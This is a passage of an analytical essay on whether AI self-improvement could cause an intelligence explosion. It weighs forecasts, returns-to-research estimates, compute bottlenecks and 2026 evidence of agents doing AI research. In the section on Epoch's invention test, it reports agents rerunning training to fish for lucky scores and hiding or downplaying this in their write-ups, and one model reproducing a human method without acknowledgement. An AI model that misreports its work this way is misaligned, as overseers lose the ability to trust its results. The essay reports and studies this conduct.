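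Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. The average number of children per woman fell from about five to 2.2, and Hart reports a projected population peak of 10.3 billion later this century. In Chalmers's terms, this choice was a motivational defeater, since people could have continued the trend but did not want to.

Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, insists in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never believed the date. On Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to control population growth deliberately, and to see that past data are a poor guide to any system that can regulate itself. If so, critics are wrong to treat the paper as a naive prediction, but it is still a good warning for AI forecasters, because companies and governments can also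 react to a trend, and no curve fitted to earlier data includes their reaction.

### What a stretch of data can establish

Several versions of the singularity forecast are mathematically coherent. AI could improve faster than exponentially for a while and then level off far above the human level. It could also reach that level by exponential growth alone, if the doubling time were short enough. Even growth to a literal infinity is coherent, but a forecaster who expects it has to explain how the generation time could keep shrinking towards zero. An exponential trend cannot be used to predict a date when growth becomes infinite, because an exponential curve is finite at every date.

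Data cannot confirm that growth literally runs to infinity. If two systems start at 1 with k at 1/18 per month, and one has an exponent of 1 and the other 1.01, the first grows a thousandfold in 124 months and the second in 120. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish them reliably, even though only the second ever reaches infinity, after 150 years.

More precise measurements would not solve the problem, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including the part still to come. A system could follow an exponent of 2 exactly until it was a thousand times as capable as at the start, then slow down because it had run out of useful data. Slow growth now could also be followed by an explosion. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the rate kept rising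 by ten percentage points a month, growth would be super-exponential but never reach infinity, though many people would take those first three months for the start of a hyperbola.

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent p from companies' own records, by comparing the percentage change in the speed of improvement with the percentage change in capability. This is a reasonable way to tell whether progress has been accelerating. Ord would count an estimate above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion, because p can change later.

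The estimate also depends on where the scale starts, although Jafari and colleagues claim that such choices don't affect it. Suppose an AI system improves by 4 points a year when its score is 2, and by 16 points a year when its score is 4. Doubling the score quadruples the speed, so the exponent is 2. If the testers had added 10 points to every score, the same speeds would occur at scores of 12 and 14, and the estimated exponent would be about 9.

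Generation times are easier to measure. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their main training stages take. If rounds shortened from six months to three months and then to six weeks, that would be evidence for his second phase. If they stayed at six months, singular growth would be impossible while that lasted, but each round could still bring a larger improvement than the one before.

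## Why self-improvement might slow down

Self-improvement might slow down after a few rounds. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the singularity forecast: it carries a heavy burden of proof, ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits constrain growth, and ability grows more slowly than computing power.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Few things keep growing faster through many orders of magnitude, so defenders of the forecast have to do more than show that such growth is physically possible to make it credible. Feedback alone is also not unusual. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips.

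Defenders can reply that growth has accelerated for long periods before. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that population and economic growth sped up substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. That acceleration ended in the twentieth century, but only after lasting for most of human history.

The amount of evidence a forecast needs also depends on the size of its claim. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, with no sudden jumps in ability. Their forecast needs less evidence than Bostrom's takeoff within days, but the evidence still has to show that self-improvement can overcome particular obstacles.

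### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the remaining ones are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

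Computer chips are the example closest to AI. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up this pace took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

AI systems that do research might avoid one cause of this decline. People need longer and longer to learn what others have already discovered, while machines can store and search huge amounts of knowledge. Thorstad accepts this, but answers that the easy discoveries run out whoever does the research. Tadepalli gives examples from AI research. Engineers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and nobody can make those gains again.

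Economists disagree about how general the pattern is. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* reports the objection that Bloom and colleagues measured progress on individual goods, while a firm may switch to a new product with more room for improvement when an old one becomes too hard to improve. AI researchers could likewise abandon a training method that stopped yielding gains.

A better reply is that self-improvement could continue despite the eighteen-fold fall, because it adds researchers as well as making research harder. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. If every doubling in chip capacity had also doubled the number of artificial researchers, their number would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier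 estimate that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research halved the price of computing about seven times, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be too high. Even so, chip research got harder much too slowly to stop this feedback loop, provided that doubling computing power doubles the amount of research done.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

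Suppose AI research consists of ten steps that each take a day, and AI systems can speed up nine of them. If they do those nine steps ten times as fast, the whole process takes 1.9 days instead of ten, which is about five times as fast. Even if the nine steps took no time, the last one would still take a day, so the process would be only ten times as fast. Thorstad uses this arithmetic, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to slow an intelligence explosion. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly start building all of these thousands of times faster.

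The limit of ten applies only while the slow part remains a tenth of the work. If AI systems can speed up most of that part too, leaving only 1 per cent of the work slow, the limit rises to a hundred. Thorstad's argument therefore works best against an overnight explosion. Over several years, the outcome depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work.

Physical limits are harder to remove. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat when engineers push too much energy through them, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Many forecasters expect Moore's law to end in the 2020s or think it already has. Engineers may get around some of these limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they try.

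Eth and Davidson consider an intelligence explosion driven by better software on existing chips, which would not have to wait for new mines and factories. They agree that this kind of progress has a limit too, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of those must be the best. But they see no reason for the limit to be just above human ability. On common estimates, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. By early 2025, companies were using almost 10²⁶ operations to train their largest models. If the estimates are right, training could become nearly a hundred times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning. This comparison is very rough, partly because it leaves out what the brain has at birth as a result of evolution.

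### Limits from computational complexity

Thorstad also suggests that software may be a bottleneck. Researchers have studied search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so the best existing ones may already be close to optimal. A critic could support this with computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require.

Many results in that field depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, faster algorithms might exist, but their worst-case running time must still grow exponentially with *n*. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute it.

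Computer scientists had worked on the problem for decades without finding such an algorithm, so the fact that software has been studied for a long time is weak evidence that it is near its limit. But the refutation has no immediate practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, remains plausible and would still rule out much faster algorithms. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

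Even a proof that P and NP differ would have little bearing on self-improvement. P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis both concern the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit, while engineers need good solutions to the cases they meet. Practical programs for satisfiability problems kept improving even though no one had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Ability and computing power

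Thorstad's fifth reason is that more computing power brings disappointing gains in ability. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that computing power had grown exponentially but performance had improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in computing power.

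The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad expects critics to object to particular measures and invites them to supply one that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, is a candidate. It doubled about every 131 days after 2023, while the computing power that companies used to train the largest models had been doubling about every six months.

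Better software accounts for some of that growth. Tadepalli uses an estimate that it contributed 46 per cent, which leaves a rise of about 2.8-fold a year from computing power. On these figures, each doubling of computing power lengthened the horizon by about 70 per cent. That is less than proportional, as Thorstad expected, but much more than linear progress would suggest. The figures cover different periods, and the horizon is an imperfect measure of intelligence, so they show mainly that Thorstad's pattern does not hold on every scale.

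An older article in Communications of the ACM likewise rejected the analogy between faster chips and better AI. It argued that AI progress came in irregular bursts and that nearly all the recent advances had needed large amounts of labelled data. The claim about labelled data is now out of date, because language models learn much of what they know by predicting ordinary text. But the article's point about irregular progress is still a fair warning against predicting a date for superintelligence from a graph of chip speeds.

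### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom combines the forces for and against an explosion in one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If a system does its own design work, its optimisation power might rise in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, growth is then exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I², a growth exponent of 2, and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

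Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to improve, weak. Bostrom suggests that engineers could speed up the first brain emulation, train a system on the whole Library of Congress or run it on better hardware. All three are plausible, but none shows that gains would continue for long, and people already have access to the Library of Congress without being superintelligent. Bostrom also suggests that one software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold beyond which its general reasoning drives its own improvement. Thorstad regards these last two suggestions as restatements of the hope behind the singularity hypothesis.

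Bostrom uses history to argue that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, falls. He imagines a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, a pace he considers broadly in line with Moore's law and progress in software. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so the effort per unit halves. Thorstad replies that Bostrom misreads the history, because research effort on chips rose eighteen-fold and because doubling a chip's capacity does not make a computer twice as intelligent.

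The eighteen-fold rise in effort per doubling between 1971 and 2014 weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad supposes, because recalcitrance means effort per unit, not per doubling. A doubling added about three million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance measured in transistors fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. Correcting for the extra effort lowers the growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which still implies explosive growth.

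Thorstad's case therefore depends on his other objection. If intelligence rises by a fixed amount each time the transistor count doubles, each unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance rose steeply. The history of chips supports either side, depending on how one converts transistor counts into intelligence.

### Measuring returns to research

Recent studies avoid that conversion by measuring how efficiently AI software uses computing power. They focus on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

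The threshold is 1 because at that value the work needed for each doubling of efficiency grows as fast as the number of AI researchers. Suppose r is exactly 1 and AI systems take a month to double the efficiency of their own software. The same computers can then run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency again, cumulative research also has to double again, which takes twice as much new work as before. Twice as many researchers can do that work in the same time, so the second doubling also takes a month, and growth is exponential.

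Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so growth slows and the explosion ends.

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the reasoning that if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them, the gains are large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Eth and Davidson estimate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm for large datasets became about 28 per cent more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer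 science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. They advise treating this figure with great caution.

Other estimates use particular fields. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the loop with computing power held constant. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, while Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered language models and computer vision. Tadepalli compares their results with a new estimate:

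| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

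Eth and Davidson also report central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1.

The data are also imperfect. Several estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI systems available to do research depends on how efficiently they run. Eth and Davidson think training and running efficiency improve at similar rates, since the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every 16 months in training and every 15 months in use. The number of people who publish papers is a poor measure of research effort because it ignores how good those researchers are. Efficiency figures also miss some improvements in what models can do. Eth and Davidson think these improvements and the gains from methods such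 as fine-tuning might each double r.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but r alone does not determine how sharply. The acceleration is gentler if large teams duplicate much of their work. In the equation from economics, r is 2 when λ is 1 and β is 0.5, and also when λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises by 41 per cent in the first case but by only 7 per cent in the second. Limits on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel could therefore delay an explosion even if they did not prevent it.

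### Whether more researchers can replace computing power

These historical estimates may be too high because, while software improved, companies also bought far more computers, which let them run larger experiments. With computing power fixed, progress might be much slower. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of an explosion from software alone at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research and that nobody deliberately prevents the explosion.

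Ho and Whitfill make a larger correction. They consider a model in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for a third. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only about 26 per cent. This cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. They propose testing such assumptions with experiments that randomly assign researchers different computing budgets.

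How severe the problem is depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and computers, and only the number of researchers grows:

| Number of researchers | Research input, elasticity 0.5 | Research input, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting level) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 30 |
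| 10,000 times as many | Just under 2 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and computers is above 1, extra researchers keep adding to progress even when computers are scarce, but if it is below 1, no number of researchers can make up for the shortage.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power per employee a company used when wages rose relative to the price of computing. A large increase suggests that computing power and staff can replace each other.

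In the first version of their model, research depends on the total amount of computing power, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. In the second, it depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

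The two answers differ because models grew so quickly. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like computing replacing staff. But the largest models grew so much that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, as one would expect if staff could not replace such experiments.

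Neither result is secure. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They admit that the estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many of the wages.

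The choice between the versions matters. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only high enough returns to research. If it is below 1, software alone cannot explode unless ideas get easier to find as research advances. If ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to work around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and abundant AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the results were clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

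The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model includes a benefit from small experiments, but as long as that benefit stays the same, the conditions for an explosion do not change. Cheaper experiments do not help either if the models that researchers need to study grow at the same rate. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and there are no historical data on whether they could.

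### Efficiency and capability

The standard equation also treats AI research as a single kind of work, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The October 2026 model therefore divides research into tasks. It separates progress in efficiency (how much work a given amount of computing power does on the tasks AI can perform) from progress in capability (the share of tasks AI can perform).

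If only efficiency improves, AI gets faster at its own tasks but has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour does not grow. An explosion requires the returns on both to be above 1.

This model also shows that Thorstad's bottleneck depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks with unlimited computing power, and all the human researchers move to the remaining tenth. If no substitution is possible, the elasticity is 0 and research can become at most ten times as productive, as Thorstad says. With an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, it can become up to about 370 times as productive.

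Tadepalli estimated the returns on efficiency from the fall in the computing power that models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from three estimates based on training. Combined, they suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The resulting returns are 1.07, which means that doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This is barely more than the twofold gain that an explosion needs.

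The margin is larger for capability. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work still done by people. The estimated returns on capability are 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, after allowing for the contribution of extra computing power.

Efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle. Both conditions for an explosion hold in 49 per cent of the simulations. Efficiency alone falls short in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on noisy historical data. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates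 of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, an explosion might not happen even where both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. But the model assumes that people will always do some research tasks, and it treats better-than-human judgement about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency. Those assumptions could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

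### What each obstacle would limit

Steps that nobody can speed up limit the rate of progress. The time it takes to train a model has a similar effect once it reaches its minimum. Eth and Davidson think companies could delay this effect by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. A limit on the rate of progress would rule out a takeoff within days, but AI could still become far more capable than people over a longer period.

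Physical laws and the best possible software for a given set of chips cap how capable AI can eventually become. Progress could still accelerate before reaching that cap, perhaps for a long time. The cap would prevent a singularity only if it were close to human ability, which nobody has shown.

Either returns below 1 or a shortage of computers that extra researchers could not make up for would prevent sustained acceleration from software alone. Thorstad's point about computing power describes another such obstacle if skill at AI research improves as slowly as he expects. The burden of proof is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume without argument that these obstacles won't arise, though it does not itself limit the machines.

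Even these obstacles may not slow self-improvement if the loop includes more than software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how higher economic output could pay for more computers and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

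Self-improvement that slows down could still be disruptive. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, Eth and Davidson estimate that software would improve about thirtyfold in a year. They think that is roughly as fast as AI improved in the mid-2020s, helped by rapidly growing computing power, but this improvement would start from systems that could already do all the work of AI research.

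## How much AI research AI systems now do

AI agents already do a large part of AI research, but no AI system can yet do all of it. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and keep working for hours on its own. AI companies have published figures on how their staff use agents, and outside researchers have tested agents on research problems. Agents look much stronger in the companies' figures than in the outside tests, mainly because the two measure different things.

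### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people. Agents also fixed problems with internal software well enough that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

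OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish a task with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives the figures for longer tasks:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

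Success also varied by task, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents are also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000 (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers learned which tasks agents fail at and stopped delegating them, the success rate would rise even if agents did not improve. If they responded to better agents by delegating harder tasks, the rate would understate the improvement. OpenAI found some evidence that its researchers were delegating harder tasks, since they handed over more long tasks and more high-level tasks as the year went on.

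Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March, the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

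Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Claude agents have also run a research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

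Claude is weakest at choosing goals. Anthropic tried to measure its judgement using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It preferred the proposals of the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of comparisons, and those of the best model of April 2026 in 64 per cent. That is clear progress, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

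### Tests of invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The paper describing the technique was too new for the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on AI chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

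Epoch measured each model's improvement as a share of the human method's improvement. If the existing method scored 50 and the human one 60, for example, an agent that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15 per cent of the human gain. Sol achieved 15 per cent, or 35 per cent on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

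Both models also exaggerated their success. When they made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. If chance typically moves a score by about one point in either direction, the best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, appear to show an improvement of about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. A company that used such agents would have to pay people to check every result.

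Epoch then tried newer models, whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. The test covers only one invention, and agents might do better or worse on others.

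Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no single score. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research miss this kind of failure because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly.

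AI systems also struggle with ordinary work at a research organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the two models in the title lead Epoch's index of AI capability.

### From finished tasks to faster progress

An agent that finishes a task saves somebody time, but this speeds up research only if a shortage of human time was slowing it down. Suppose half of a team's hours go on tasks of two to four hours, and agents complete 46 per cent of those tasks without using any human time. This frees 23 per cent of the team's hours, so the team can work at most 30 per cent faster. The gain is smaller if the team spends some of the freed hours checking the agents' work, or if the research is limited by computing power rather than by staff time.

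Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer estimated that these would have taken a person four years, but the company would never have assigned anyone to the job, so it did not gain four years of research.

An experiment can measure the time saved more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model, but the task suits AI unusually well.

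METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI research as a whole has sped up. It examined data on unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main estimate, which is based on Anthropic's own index of test scores.

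Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. On the main estimate, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

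Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and the choice of scale can make steady progress look like acceleration. Still, this is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research as a whole, because it measures how fast the models improve rather than how much the agents do.

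### Mathematics and checkable answers

Mathematics offers an example of AI overtaking an expert. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

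On 2 December, Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another, in a way that respects addition and scaling. In any complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every such operator maps some smaller, nonzero subspace into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, also does this for some closed subspace. An internal Anthropic model showed that the answer is no by finding a counterexample that takes only five pages to describe, and proof-checking programs confirmed a formal version.

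Generations of specialists had failed to solve either problem, so human ability is not an upper limit for machines, at least in proving theorems. The invariant subspace result is the clearer case because the model found the argument itself. But people had posed both questions long before, so neither result shows whether a machine can choose a question worth decades of work.

Proofs suit AI because they are easy to check reliably. A company can train a model on thousands of problems and reward it only for correct answers. It can also have the model make a huge number of attempts and discard the failures. If 10,000 agents each try a problem and one attempt in a thousand is right, a proof checker picks out the ten correct proofs. If the attempts are research papers instead, and a reviewer wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the bad ones, somebody still has to separate the ten good papers from about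 500 bad ones that passed review.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is much more like mathematics than it seems. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes his view that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas, and that researchers can check the answers in both. Patel says that in every field where answers can be checked, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

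Patel is right about part of AI research. The speed of a training program is easy to measure, and Claude's results at speeding one up have been as dramatic as its results in mathematics. But Epoch's test also had a numerical score, and the agents still did badly. Each attempt used expensive chips, so the agents could not make thousands of attempts, and a lucky run could look like a discovery, which cannot happen with a proof checked in Lean. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues used had no automatic check. Progress in mathematics is therefore a good reason to expect rapid automation of some research tasks, but a weaker reason to expect it of the whole job.

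### Whether self-improvement has begun

At the end of November 2025, the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi claimed in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had ever observed the process Good described. He argued that every system built to improve itself had made modest gains for a cycle or two and then stopped, that humans had thought of every major new design, and that companies were paying more and more for each improvement.

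The claim was stronger than El Louadi's evidence for it. One graph shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025, with no sign of an explosion. But El Louadi calculated the line from the growth of computing power, using a standard formula for how computing improves models, so it would have been smooth even if AI had begun to improve its own software. Another graph shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

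Some of the argument is now out of date. Agents have designed and run an entire research project, and METR has measured an acceleration that it attributes mostly to AI. The main claim still stands, because no system has improved itself through many rounds without human involvement. Anthropic says of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train larger models.

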